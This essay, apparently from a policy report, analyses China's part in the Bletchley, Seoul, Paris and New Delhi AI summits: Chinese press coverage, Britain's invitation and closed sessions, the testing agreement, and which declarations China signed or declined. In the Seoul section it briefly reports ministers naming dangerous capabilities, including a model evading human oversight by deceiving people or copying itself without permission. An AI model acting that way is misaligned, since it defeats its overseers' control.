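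The Chinese edition of Global Times was milder than the English one. Cui and Chen (2023) wrote mostly about technical risks and Chinese regulation in *首届AI峰会落幕,《布莱奇利宣言》能否防止“智能叛变”?* ("The first AI summit closes: can the Bletchley Declaration prevent an AI mutiny?"). Their main source was Zeng Yi, an AI ethics researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who had attended the summit. Zeng told them it was not a meeting of Western countries only. He had said at a round table there that it would be even better to invite 40 or more countries the following year, and he thought the UN was the most suitable place for truly inclusive governance. Liang Huaixin, an international relations scholar in Beijing, came closest to an accusation by listing Western control of AI platforms among the problems that rules should address, but neither Liang nor Zeng mentioned a small circle.

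Lu and colleagues had been much more suspicious of Britain than Zeng was, but they also wanted China to compete for the leading role in making international AI rules (争取国际规则建构的主导权), which is roughly what they accused Britain of doing. This suggests that they objected more to who was leading than to one country leading, though their criticism of Britain could still be right.

A handful of articles is too few to compare coverage in the two languages overall. The tone was sharper in English, possibly because Global Times and China Daily were answering British newspaper stories about spies and bans, which mattered less to readers in China.

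The English-language coverage was not uniformly hostile either. Global Times' editorial of 1 November called the invitation the right decision and welcomed the summit as an opportunity for discussion, regardless of Britain's "subjective calculations". In *Bletchley Declaration*, Naderi (2023), a London-based commentator writing for the state broadcaster CGTN, hoped that Britain would act as a go-between for China, the United States and the EU, and did not allege containment. Later that month, the introduction to Global Times' *Leading experts hail China’s initiative on AI governance, call for global efforts* (2023) called the declaration a "world-first" agreement.

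Chinese officials were more restrained than the experts in the country's newspapers. Zheng Zeguang, the ambassador in London, wrote an article for The Times on 11 November, which was the obvious place to complain about the closed sessions. The full text, in the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Chinese Ambassador to the UK Zheng Zeguang Publishes an Article* (2023), contains no such complaint. Zheng wrote that China was ready to work with the international community, "including the UK", but he repeated the objection to "exclusive groups" from the Global AI Governance Initiative, which the Chinese Ministry of Commerce published in English. An ambassador has to be polite to his hosts, so his silence about the sessions is weak evidence that Beijing was content.

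### Could any invitation have counted against the "tactical exception"?

On 2 November Global Times also cited unnamed "analysts" who argued that China was too big to ignore, so Western countries were trying to entice it into cooperation in some areas while trying to "alienate and crack down on" it in others. The analysts called this hypocritical and expected it to damage global cooperation on AI.

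This is the closest that Chinese commentary of those weeks came to calling the invitation a tactical exception, though no commentator is known to have used that phrase or a Chinese equivalent. The analysts described a mixture of enticement and pressure. They did not mention the invitation directly or say that Britain had made an exception to containment. Their comments support that reading only if one adds the claim that pressure is the real policy and enticement a tactic that serves it.

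Their statement is mostly true as a description of Western policy, and British ministers hardly disputed it. In August 2023 Cleverly had said that Britain was "clear-eyed" about its fundamental disagreements with China but needed a pragmatic working relationship with it, and Global Times had printed his words. It is odd to call a policy hypocritical when the foreign secretary has announced it. The disagreement is about motive. The tactical-exception reading treats an invitation to China as enticement and a session closed to China as the crackdown, so no single invitation, however generous, could have counted against it.

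The obvious reply is that a view compatible with both invitation and exclusion explains neither. Someone who holds it can describe each event afterwards, but could not have said beforehand which would happen. It also follows that they cannot claim the exclusions as evidence. Suppose someone does not yet know whether Britain will invite China. Their belief in containment has to equal the average of what they would believe after each answer, weighted by how likely they think each answer is:

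belief now = (chance of an invitation × belief after an invitation) + (chance of no invitation × belief after no invitation)

If China's exclusion from the summit would have made someone more confident of containment, its invitation must make them less confident, if only slightly. Likewise, a critic who counts the sessions closed to China as evidence of containment has to count those open to it as evidence against containment, though the two need not carry equal weight.

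Defenders of the tactical-exception reading can reasonably answer part of this reply. Governments do pursue mixed policies, as Trager's Cold War example shows, and the case for containment could rest on chip controls instead of Bletchley. The reply therefore shows that Bletchley does not support the reading, but the reading could still be true.

Defenders of the containment view could also say that they expect partial admission, which is what happened. But the analysts' comment came too late to be a real prediction. Global Times published it after the summit had opened and Dowden had confirmed the closed sessions, and the Guardian had already reported the plan for a restricted invitation in September.

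The reading can be tested once someone specifies which areas are for enticement and which are for crackdown. One could claim, for example, that Western governments will invite China wherever its signature gives a text more authority, and exclude it wherever participants share technical knowledge or make decisions. Either admitting China to a joint programme for testing advanced models or leaving it out of a large summit that only issues a declaration would count strongly against that claim.

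Even with this version, it would be hard to tell containment from ordinary caution. A British government that worried about espionage but did not want to hold China back would also invite China to the speeches and keep it away from the technical details. The two motives would lead to different decisions where there is nothing sensitive to protect. A cautious host would have no reason to ignore Chinese proposals about, say, the representation of developing countries, or to keep China out of a discussion of general principles, while a host bent on containment might do both.

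## How the UK invited China, and on what terms

Rishi Sunak announced the summit in June 2023 and originally said it would be open to "like-minded" countries, a phrase that hardly suggested China, according to Hughes (2023), in *China invited to Sunak's AI summit despite Westminster spy row*. On 1 November a Chinese vice minister spoke at the opening plenary, but he was not on Britain's list for the prime minister's own meeting the next day. British ministers' reasons for including China only partially matter more to the charge of containment than the invitation itself.

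### Objections from allies

By August 2023 British officials wanted to invite China. Global Times relayed a report in the Japanese business newspaper Nikkei, based on Japanese and British government sources, that Britain was "keen" to do so and that Japan had told Britain it would not support the idea. Japan thought the G7 should reach some agreement of its own before China joined top-level talks. It also had an interest in protecting the G7's talks on generative AI, which G7 leaders had launched in Hiroshima that May and which the Japanese government hoped to lead.

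The evidence for the American opposition that China Daily alleged in September is weaker. Air Street Press, the publication of a London venture capital firm, mentioned a report that Britain was going ahead over the objections of the EU, the United States and Japan. The most detailed account, *China's anticipated presence at UK AI summit defies opposition*, reads like an automated rewrite of another outlet's article, so it deserves little weight. In that account, American and EU officials had reservations but left the decision to London. People in the AI industry who knew of the British discussions thought China might join the policy talks but not the main diplomatic events.

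If that is roughly right, Washington had doubts but did not veto the invitation. That would fit how American officials acted in public. President Biden's science adviser praised the invitation, and the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, shared a stage with the Chinese delegate, Wu Zhaohui. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre who attended the first day, called the invitation "a very big call" in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*. He presumed that Sunak had secured American consent, but this was also a guess.

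China Daily may therefore have been right that some American officials objected. But the best-documented objection came from Japan and was about timing. Japan reportedly wanted the G7 to agree first and did not argue that China should never take part.

### From the spy case to the invitation

James Cleverly visited Beijing at the end of August, the first British foreign secretary to do so in five years. Within weeks, the public learned that police had arrested a parliamentary researcher in March on suspicion of spying for China. The researcher said he was completely innocent. A Financial Times report, reposted by Today in the Markets, described a backlash within Sunak's party against engagement with China. Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, told the newspaper he fully understood the risks China posed to national security, but called talks about its part in the summit "positive".

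The Guardian reported on 16 September that Sunak was considering keeping Chinese officials out of the second day. The spy case probably made it harder for him to offer China more, but the idea of a limited role seems to predate the case. If the rewritten article is accurate, people close to the planning were already discussing partial access before Cleverly's trip, when the arrest was still secret.

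When Cleverly confirmed the invitation on 19 September, the government did not suggest that it had changed its view of China. He described British policy as protecting the country's institutions and infrastructure, aligning with partners, and engaging with China where in the national interest. Downing Street added that it was still discussing exactly how China would take part, and that each country would choose its own representative. When reporters asked whether China now counted as like-minded, Sunak's spokesman avoided the question and called China an authoritarian country that posed "a significant challenge".

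The programme that the UK government published on 16 October offered China more than some Chinese commentators expected. Four of the eight roundtables planned for the first day were about responses to risks, including one on what the international community should do. Zhao Chen, the scholar who spoke to Kankanews, thought the first day was about risks and the second about responses. A delegation admitted only to the first day could still discuss responses, though not with the leaders who met on the second.

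On 26 October Sunak defended the invitation in his speech on AI, and Liz Truss asked him to reconsider it. Dowden said the same day that Beijing had accepted, but Sunak told reporters he could not say "with 100% certainty" that Chinese officials would come, according to LBC's *UK will wait and see if China attends AI summit, says Sunak* (2023).

### The case against inviting China

In her letter, quoted at length in City AM's *'No reasonable person' can expect China to play by AI rules*, Truss accused the Chinese state of using technology to oppress millions of people and to attack freedom and democracy. She argued that Beijing did not share the summit's purpose because it saw AI as "a means of state control and a tool for national security". She also reminded Sunak that Dowden, as digital secretary in 2020, had decided to remove Huawei's equipment from Britain's 5G network. She thought the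 concerns behind that decision should have guided the guest list too.

The Huawei precedent supports a narrower conclusion than Truss drew. A company that supplies a country's phone network may gain access to sensitive systems, and removing its equipment later is expensive. A minister who speaks at a conference gains neither advantage. The precedent is a much better reason to keep Chinese officials away from detailed test results for AI models than to keep them out of a plenary.

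Truss also wrote that "no reasonable person" would expect China to keep to anything agreed at such a summit, given its attitude to international law. That doubt matters most where other countries would lose something by trusting China, such as in an arrangement to share information about dangerous capabilities. The Bletchley Declaration was voluntary and nobody gave up much by signing it, so a broken promise would have done little harm.

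Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gave Henshall a related reason for pessimism. He said American diplomats often complained that when they tried to treat climate change, space debris and biological risks as shared problems, China subordinated them to its rivalry with the United States. If China did the same with AI safety, inviting it would produce more speeches than cooperation.

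Iain Duncan Smith, a former Conservative leader, said the government's stance "smells of appeasement" and that engaging with China only made Britain look weak. But Bob Seely, a Conservative MP who also wanted a tougher policy on China, told Forrest and Devlin (2023), in *Liz Truss 'deeply disturbed' by Sunak's invitation to China*, that the invitation was broadly good news. He accepted that China might see what everyone was doing and then go its own way, but he did not want to shut it out before talks had begun.

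Air Street Press made a fuller argument than the politicians. It said that Chinese AI regulation served political control more than safety. The rules on generative AI, for instance, required content to reflect "Socialist Core Values" and banned the subversion of state power. Air Street Press also doubted that the Chinese government could be an honest partner in managing disasters, because it had covered up the 2002 SARS outbreak for four months and suppressed doctors' early warnings about Covid-19.

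The article's second complaint was that, in international bodies, China had broken commitments it made on joining the World Trade Organization and had tried to move internet standards into a UN agency where only states can negotiate. It also said that the organisers of China's first World Internet Conference slipped a draft communiqué under delegates' hotel room doors after midnight and gave them until eight in the morning to suggest changes. If that is accurate, Chinese officials used a crude form of the rule-writing that Lu and colleagues found in British diplomacy.

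These examples are good reasons to distrust Chinese promises, but they don't settle whether to invite China, because the case for inviting it can be made without relying on its good intentions. Martin shared the concern about surveillance but supported the invitation because leaving China out would do nothing to slow its development of AI. Tobias Ellwood, then chair of the House of Commons Defence Committee, also defended China's presence. He compared AI to nuclear power and argued that its dangers would cross borders unless every country was involved from the start.

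Air Street Press's final argument was that, even if China acted in good faith, democracies should settle their own position first, in the kind of like-minded forum Britain had originally suggested. They had not yet agreed whether they were trying to prevent catastrophes, set standards for fair use or widen access to AI, and each aim would need different institutions. Japan reportedly made a similar objection. The main difficulty with this plan, already raised at GovAI's workshop, is that China would be less likely to adopt rules it had not helped to create.

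The argument is reasonable, but it concedes a good deal to the Chinese critics, who accused Western governments of writing the rules among themselves and presenting them to everyone else. Air Street Press was recommending that Western governments write the rules among themselves.

### Where was Wu on 2 November?

Britain named the participants in only some of the meetings on the second day. The National's *Rishi Sunak to lead talks at first AI safety summit* (2023) listed those expected at Sunak's session for governments. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), a set of summaries published the next day, describes three roundtables that other ministers chaired but does not name any country that took part.

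| Meeting on 2 November | Chair | Subject | Named participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session for governments | Sunak | International priorities for the next five years | United States, EU, Italy, France, Germany, Australia and the UN in person; Japan, South Korea and Singapore by video |
| Session with AI companies | Sunak | Testing new models | Ten countries, the EU and ten companies, going by the resulting statement |
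| Roundtable | Dowden | Priorities up to 2028 | None |
| Roundtable | Michelle Donelan, technology secretary | Next steps, model risks and election disinformation | None |
| Roundtable | Cleverly and Donelan | AI's opportunities and further collaboration | None |

The Chinese science ministry said that Wu had attended a ministerial meeting that day, and Reuters took this to be the senior meeting from which he had seemed to be absent. When a journalist had asked Sunak why he had excluded China from the final day, Sunak had avoided the question and said that China had been involved, as he had hoped. His government would not say which countries had attended which meetings.

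Wu may have sat in on Sunak's session without Britain disclosing it. Or he may have attended one of the roundtables, most likely Donelan's, which would make both governments' accounts true.

The roundtable seems more likely. The Chinese ministry described a ministerial meeting, and the programme had said that Donelan would "reconvene international counterparts" while Sunak met his small group. Wu had been one of her counterparts the day before. Dowden had said publicly that China might not belong in the like-minded sessions, so letting Wu into the most prominent of them would have been odd. Horsfall's opinion piece in the South China Morning Post, *For global AI regulation to succeed, China must have a seat*, also fits. He wrote that Chinese officials attended both days but that Britain did not invite them to a public meeting on AI's safety and security risks.

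If Wu was at a roundtable, Britain's silence about him is much less suspicious, because Britain did not name any of the countries at those meetings. He would still have been in a different room from the leaders, but he would have heard a substantive discussion. At Donelan's roundtable, participants discussed how to evaluate the risks of frontier AI and asked countries to nominate experts to advise on a new scientific report about it.

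This would also mean that newspapers had overstated the ban. Forrest and Devlin had reported a week earlier that Chinese officials would not be invited to the second day at all. The government may then have softened its plan, or the report may have been wrong about the roundtables, as it was about the weekday of the summit's first day.

### What the testing agreement said

China did not join the agreement on safety testing, which the UK government set out in a statement as chair of the summit. The parties were the EU and ten countries that Britain called like-minded. Ten companies also took part, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and France's Mistral. None of the companies was Chinese, although Alibaba and Tencent attended the summit.

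Until then, companies had tested their own models. The governments now accepted a growing role in making sure that outsiders evaluated frontier models developed in their countries, both before and after release. The tests would look for capabilities that could harm national security, public safety or society. Governments would work on these with other governments that had "aligned interests and relevant capabilities", and would plan to:

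- invest in their own ability to test models, depending on their circumstances
- develop best practices and shared methods of testing
- arrange exchanges of staff and joint research
- share test results with countries where a model would be deployed, if they could do so safely.

British officials later made the agreement sound firmer than it was. In the chair's statement on the whole summit, the UK government wrote that a number of countries had "agreed to state-led testing". In *Update on the AI Safety Summit*, Scully (2023) told Parliament that the participating countries had "committed" to developing evaluations and safety research. In the agreement itself, governments mostly said what they planned to do. In the UK government's press release, *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, Germany said it was "interestedly taking notice" of Britain's new AI Safety Institute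 and looked forward to exploring cooperation.

China therefore lost little on paper. The promise to share results would hardly have helped it, since the promise covered countries where a model was in use, and RUSI had noted that ChatGPT was not available to Chinese consumers. The larger loss was a place in the group that would develop testing methods. The parties said they would look to cooperate with "further countries", but the leaders who built on the agreement six months later, in the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), represented the same ten countries and the EU.

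China was one of 18 governments, out of 28 at the summit, that did not join the testing agreement in their own name. The others included India, Brazil, Israel, Switzerland and New Zealand, as well as Spain, Ireland and the Netherlands, which had some representation as EU members. The count of 28 comes from the attendance list in Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, KOMORI Takuo's Participation* (2023), which has 27 governments besides Britain's.

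A lack of powerful AI models or testing expertise could explain why many of these countries were absent, but it is a much weaker explanation for China's absence. RUSI reported that Chinese language models were thought to be two to three years behind the best American ones, but Australia and Singapore had nothing at the frontier either. The British press release described the parties as "leading AI nations", which is what Cleverly had called China when he explained why Britain had to invite it.

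### Possible reasons for keeping China out of Sunak's sessions

The only explanation a British minister gave on the record was Dowden's remark that it might not be appropriate for China to join like-minded countries in some sessions. He made it the day before the meeting, so it was not an excuse invented afterwards, and it matches the Guardian's report from September. But he did not say why those countries needed to meet without China, so the remark doesn't explain much.

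Reuters suggested that diplomatic protocol may also have been a reason, since Wu was junior to the other participants. Sunak's guests included the US vice president and the president of the European Commission, and seating a vice minister among them could have been awkward. Japan also had a vice minister at Bletchley Park but joined Sunak's session by video, presumably so that someone more senior could speak.

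Protocol is a poor explanation for the original decision, though. The Guardian reported the proposed restriction three days before Cleverly confirmed the invitation. Britain was then letting each country choose its own representative, so it could not have known that China would send someone junior. Protocol might explain why Wu was not in the group photograph, or why nobody made a late exception for him.

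The last possibility is that Britain left China out because China would not agree to the testing plan. Reuters reported speculation that Britain wanted to present a united front, and the Chinese ministry declined to say why China had not agreed. But China could easily have been missing from the agreement because Britain had not invited it to the session. Reports of a restricted second day came weeks before the agreement, which favours this second explanation. The UN was also on the list for Sunak's session on priorities but is not a party to the testing statement, so agreeing to the tests does not seem to have been a condition of entry, at least for that session.

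### Exclusion, concession or caution?

Britain became more open to China over time, which is hard to explain if it had meant to exclude China from the start. The government first planned a summit of like-minded countries, which would have kept China out without any fuss. It then invited China despite Japanese objections and a spy scandal, gave Wu a place in the opening plenary, and may have admitted him to a ministerial meeting on the second day. All of this is also consistent with the view that Britain wanted China's signature on other people's rules, but then the restrictions alone don't favour that view over a more innocent one.

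Ordinary security caution explains the testing agreement well. Officials who test whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon may learn how to build one. A government that suspects another of espionage has good reason not to share such work, whatever it thinks of the other's economic rise. Caution explains Sunak's session on international priorities less well, because the subject was general and Dowden's roundtable covered almost the same ground. Leaders may have wanted to speak frankly about China, which is a different reason from protecting secrets.

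Caution also doesn't explain the group's membership. New Zealand belongs to the Five Eyes, the intelligence-sharing alliance that includes Britain and the United States, but did not join the testing agreement. The ten countries were the G7 members plus Australia, South Korea and Singapore. Japan had wanted the G7 to agree on its own position before anyone brought in China, and the closed sessions nearly gave it that within the same summit.

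This makes a concession to allies the best explanation for the shape of the second day, though this is inferred from the membership and from second-hand reports of what Japan wanted. A concession to domestic critics is less convincing as the main cause, because Truss wrote to Sunak urging him to cancel the invitation even after newspapers had reported the restrictions. The restrictions may have reassured more moderate Conservatives who worried about espionage.

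A concession to an ally can still have the effect that Chinese critics complained about. If Britain agrees to an ally's request to keep China out while the G7 settles its position, China is excluded from the part of the process that sets the terms, even if British ministers would have preferred to include it. That would give some support to the charge that the rules were being written without China, but it would not show that Britain itself aimed to hold China back.

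The evidence would be clearer if either government said whether Britain had shown China the testing text before 2 November. If Britain made an offer and China refused it, the restriction would look like a result of disagreement. If Britain made no offer, it had decided in advance that a country it called indispensable to AI safety would have no part in planning the tests.

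## What China signed and what it did not

China signed the main text at every summit except Seoul. What that shows depends on what each text required and whether Chinese officials were in the room. A government may sign because it shares the purpose of a text or because the text requires nothing of it. A country may be missing from a text because it refused to sign or because nobody asked it to, and the published lists look the same in both cases.

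### The Bletchley Declaration

The governments at Bletchley were much firmer about the dangers of AI than about what they would do about them. In the text the UK government published, they attributed part of the risk of catastrophic harm to "issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning that an AI system might do things its developers never intended. They were especially worried about cyber security and biotechnology.

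China gave up little by agreeing to these passages, although a government that considered AI safety purely a Western pretext would have had some reason to object to them. Two weeks earlier, China had already called, in its own Global AI Governance Initiative, for AI to stay under human control.

The promises are vaguer. The signatories "resolve" to cooperate, keep talking and support an international research network on frontier AI safety, and they "encourage" developers to be open about how they measure dangerous capabilities. No government committed to testing a particular model, passing a law or reporting to anyone. Each could set policy according to its own "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks", a phrase that appears twice. China could therefore sign and keep its existing AI rules, including those on political content that Air Street Press had criticised.

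The signature is modest evidence of shared purpose. China accepted a description of the problem that its own scientists also accepted, and it made no commitment it could later break. The same is true of the other 27 countries and the EU.

### What Wu Zhaohui asked for

Wu's speech at the opening plenary went beyond the declaration. He wanted developing countries to have more "representation and voice" in AI governance, and he called for AI technologies to be available to the public "under open-source terms", according to ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides*. NDTV reported that he also said countries had equal rights to develop and use AI whatever their size. This was probably also a complaint about American chip controls on China.

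His position on safety itself was close to that of his hosts. According to Concordia AI, he called for stronger management of technological risks and for keeping AI under human control. RTHK, Hong Kong's public broadcaster, reported in *Humans must control AI, minister tells global summit* (2023) that China would work with Western governments to manage the risks.

Wu got little of what he asked for. The governments at Bletchley welcomed policies to help developing countries build AI capacity. They addressed those countries' say in the rules only by agreeing that international collaboration should try to involve "a broad range of partners". The declaration contains nothing about open-source models or equal rights to develop AI.

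His call for open source was also contentious among the Chinese attendees. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences chaired a roundtable on unpredictable advances in AI, and ITPro quoted him asking how anyone could prevent misuse of large models that were "open to everyone". Zeng proposed that every country should have something like an AI safety institute, with a network to connect them. The British and American governments were starting to build roughly what he described.

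China signed the Bletchley declaration even though it omitted most of China's requests. Sunak later told Elon Musk that he was pleased China had signed the same text as everyone else, and called it "a good start". If the charge is that Britain sought to contain China by writing the rules, this would count as a success for Britain. But the declaration contained no rules, so there was little for Britain to write.

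### Two different absences in Seoul

The Seoul summit of May 2024 produced two main texts without China's signature, for what were probably quite different reasons.

The hosts did not invite China to the leaders' online session on 21 May, which produced the Seoul Declaration. In the version that Australia's Department of Industry reproduced, the leaders promised to "protect and promote democratic values" and to keep supporting the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct for AI developers. China could hardly have signed that text unchanged, but because it was not invited, its absence is not evidence about Chinese policy.

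The ministers' session the next day was open to China. The UK government's press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, said that China took part in person in that day's discussions on AI safety, with people from government, companies, universities and civil society. The ministers then issued the Seoul Ministerial Statement without China.

A Japanese government account makes this absence look more deliberate. *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji's participation* (2024), from the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, lists the main participants and, separately, the governments that adopted the statement. Of the 19 governments on the first list, only China is missing from the second.

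Brazil and Ireland, the other Bletchley signatories missing from the statement, are not on the Japanese list of participants, so perhaps they did not attend. That list may well be incomplete, because it covers only "main participants" and nine countries adopted the statement without being on it. Still, China seems to have been the only government known to have been at the session that did not adopt the statement.

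At least one account says that China did sign the ministerial statement. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *South Korea's Tech Prowess Takes Centre Stage at AI Seoul Summit* reports that Chinese representatives and companies came to the ministers' session and a parallel forum, "where they signed ministerial and business statements". But the official text of the ministerial statement names every party, and China is not among them. Two press reports from the day, MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) and Landi's *Nations agree to develop shared risk thresholds for AI* (2024), also say that China attended but did not sign.

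The mistake may have come from how the countries were counted. Asia Business Daily's *Promoting Low-Power AI Semiconductors*, a South Korean report, put the number of participating countries at 28, which is the total if the EU is counted as a country. Bletchley's total, which included China, was also 28.

None of these accounts gives China's reason. The headline of the consultancy Trivium China's coverage, *China holds back at Seoul AI summit* (2024), suggests a choice but doesn't explain it. All of these sources are foreign, and Chinese officials may have given a reason at home.

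### What the ministers agreed

The Ministerial Statement is more specific than the Bletchley Declaration, though still voluntary. Ministers recognised their growing role in promoting "credible external evaluations" of frontier models developed in their countries, where those models could pose severe risks. They also hoped to have proposals for risk thresholds ready before the Paris summit.

The ministers described two kinds of dangerous capability. A model might give meaningful help to terrorists or other non-state groups trying to make chemical or biological weapons. Or it might evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They also planned for AI safety institutes and similar bodies to share evaluation datasets and work together on safety testing guidelines.

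British officials again described the result as somewhat firmer than it was. In their press release, they said that countries had agreed to develop "shared risk thresholds". This wording would have given Chinese officials more to worry about than the statement itself, in which ministers planned to work with companies, researchers and civil society to identify thresholds but did not say that every country would use the same ones.

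The statement also covers subjects that China usually likes. Ministers supported access to AI for small firms and universities, work with developing countries on skills, and those countries' participation in governance discussions. They went a little further than the governments at Bletchley had in meeting Wu's request for a greater voice for developing countries. China still did not sign, so language about inclusion was evidently not enough.

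### Zhipu AI's commitment

The day before the ministers met, Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer of large language models, agreed to something quite similar. It was one of 16 companies that made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, as The Star's *16 top AI firms make new safety commitments at Seoul summit* (2024) reported. The others included OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta.

The companies promised to publish frameworks for measuring the risks of their models. According to *Seoul AI Summit Spurs Safety Agreements*, they would set risk thresholds with their home governments and outside evaluators, and in line with international agreements. If a model passed a threshold and the company could not reduce the risk, it would stop developing that model. On paper, Zhipu committed to more than China would have by signing the Ministerial Statement, because the companies' pledge specifies what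 should happen once a model passes a threshold.

A company's promise does not bind its government, and the commitments were voluntary. But a Chinese AI company would be unlikely to make such a promise in front of foreign governments if it expected to anger officials in Beijing. This makes it less likely that the Chinese government objected to the whole idea of risk thresholds.

Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, made a similar case to the ministers. He called for countries to agree on "red lines" for AI, test models for early signs of danger and prepare shared responses for models that crossed a threshold. He also said, according to the transcript Concordia AI published, that a major Chinese think tank and two major laboratories, all with government backing, were already testing models for threats such as cyber attacks. Tse did not speak for his government, but if he was right about the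 testing, a lack of expertise does not explain why China stayed out.

### Paris, where the US and UK refused

China sent Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing to the Paris summit in February 2025, a more senior delegate than Wu, the vice minister who had gone to Bletchley. Table.Media's *AI summit in Paris* (2025) described Zhang as a special envoy. RTHK (2025) reported him saying that China was willing to work with other countries to safeguard security and share what it had achieved in AI. Wu had taken much the same tone at Bletchley.

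China signed the Paris Statement, which surprised some observers, according to *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration* (Hallam, 2025). The US and UK, which had done the most to set up the testing agreement at Bletchley, did not sign.

JD Vance, the American vice president, said in his speech that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry" and that nobody would turn American AI into a tool for authoritarian censorship. Without naming China, he also warned countries against buying cheap technology from authoritarian regimes. A spokesman for Keir Starmer, the British prime minister, said the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and avoided some of the "harder questions" about national security.

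Some suspected that Britain was simply following Washington. The British government denied this and said it did not know the American reasons, according to a BBC report relayed in Asia Business Daily's *Adoption of 'Paris Declaration' Amid US-UK Absence*. Britain's official explanation fits its earlier policy. Ministers in Seoul had hoped for proposals on risk thresholds before the Paris summit, but the Paris Statement does not mention thresholds.

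France and India, the co-chairs, had produced a very different text. The Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) is a near-final version, which EU governments received three days before the summit. Its priorities include jobs, the environment, wider access to AI and fair conditions for innovation. Safety gets a short paragraph near the end, in which the signatories "commend" the Bletchley and Seoul summits and "note" the voluntary commitments made there.

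In Paris, China signed a statement that praised the Seoul summit, nine months after declining to sign the ministers' statement in Seoul. The sentence about Seoul was not binding, and "note" is a weak word. But if China had regarded Seoul as an illegitimate exercise by a small circle, it might have asked the French to remove the sentence.

The Paris text is also much closer to what Wu asked for in 2023. The signatories supported open AI models and help for developing countries to build AI capacity, and they reaffirmed plans agreed at the UN for a global dialogue on AI governance. This counts against the claim that the hosts of these summits ignore China's proposals. But France and India probably had their own reasons to want all of this, so the overlap is weak evidence that China influenced the text.

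The American refusal was useful to China afterwards. China Daily (2025) cited analysts who thought it made China's own Global AI Governance Initiative more relevant.

### The texts side by side

China's endorsement of the New Delhi Declaration in February 2026 is the least informative of its signatures, because the text committed signatories to very little.

| Text | Parties | Testing and risk thresholds | Inclusion and development | Was China invited to the session? | Did China sign? |
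|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU | General support for safety testing; each country may classify risks itself | Help for developing countries to build AI capacity | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul Declaration | 10 countries and the EU | Cooperation between safety institutes | Closing digital divides, alongside democratic values | No | No |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 27 countries and the EU | External evaluations; plans to identify thresholds | Developing countries to take part in discussions of governance | Yes | No |
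| Paris Statement | About 60 countries and blocs | No new commitments | AI capacity, open models and a UN dialogue | Yes | Yes |
| New Delhi Declaration | 89 endorsers | No commitments | Voluntary platforms that endorsers "take note of" | Yes | Yes |

### Does China avoid texts on testing and thresholds?

China appears to sign general principles and stay out of anything that would bring governments closer to checking its models. It did not join the Bletchley testing agreement either.

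But China was not invited to the leaders' session in Seoul, and probably not to the session that produced the testing agreement. Its failure to sign a text it was not offered is not evidence of its preferences. Without those two cases, the pattern rests on the Ministerial Statement alone, the only one of these texts that included specific language on thresholds and came from a session that a Chinese delegation attended.

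The summits on military uses of AI provide something like a second case. In The Hague in 2023, China joined a "call to action" that contained no legal commitments. At the follow-up in Seoul in September 2024, it did not endorse a more detailed "blueprint", according to DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use*. Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, said that the first meeting had been more about shared understanding and that governments were now moving towards action. China had likewise joined the statement at Bletchley but not the later one from the ministers' session at the Seoul AI summit.

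This case also weakens the pattern because China's refusal to sign the blueprint is poor evidence that it rejected the section on nuclear weapons. Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024) reported that the blueprint called for humans, not AI, to make the key decisions about using them. China later agreed with the United States to limit AI in the control of nuclear weapons, one of the joint steps that Siddiqui and colleagues listed. It may have disliked something else in the blueprint, or preferred to make the commitment directly to Washington. India and Israel also attended and did not sign, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit*, and nobody would attribute their decisions to Western containment.

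China probably does not object to testing as such. The Bletchley Declaration, which China signed, says that developers of unusually powerful systems have a strong responsibility to make them safe, including by testing them. It also lists "tools for safety testing" among the things governments should work on. China's own Global AI Governance Initiative supports a system for testing and assessing AI by level of risk.

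A narrower explanation fits better, which is that China may be willing to test its own models against its own levels of risk but unwilling to let foreigners help set those levels. At Bletchley, governments accepted that each country might classify risks in its own way. In Seoul, ministers wanted to identify thresholds together with other countries and with companies, and to promote evaluations by outsiders. China's initiative strongly emphasizes national sovereignty, which is consistent with this explanation.

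Signing would also have been a bigger concession for China than for most of the 27 countries. A promise to promote outside evaluations of domestically developed frontier models has little effect on a country like Rwanda, which has no frontier developers. China had several companies building large models, and the promise might have led to awkward questions about them. This can't fully explain why China didn't sign, though, because the United States signed despite having the most to lose from such evaluations.

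### Other explanations for Seoul

Chinese officials may have received the text too late. Summit texts often change until the last few days, and a Chinese delegation would presumably need approval from several ministries. According to the Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025), EU governments opened a written procedure to approve the Paris Statement on 5 February 2025. They had to extend it twice and finished on the evening of 6 February, less than four days before the summit. If the Seoul hosts worked to a similar timetable, a cautious government could easily have run out of time.

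But 27 other governments signed the Seoul statement on the day, and lateness explains only why China did not sign then. Governments sometimes add their names later, as New Zealand did when it joined the Bletchley Declaration in October 2024, almost a year after the summit. China is not known to have tried to do so with the Seoul statement.

Or China may have objected to particular wording. In the leaders' declaration, the most likely obstacles were the references to democratic values and to the G7's code of conduct, but the ministers' statement contains neither. The ministers' statement does mention human rights, but so do the Bletchley and Paris texts, which China signed. It also doesn't give the UN a role in governing AI, which China had asked for in its initiative, but the Bletchley Declaration didn't either.

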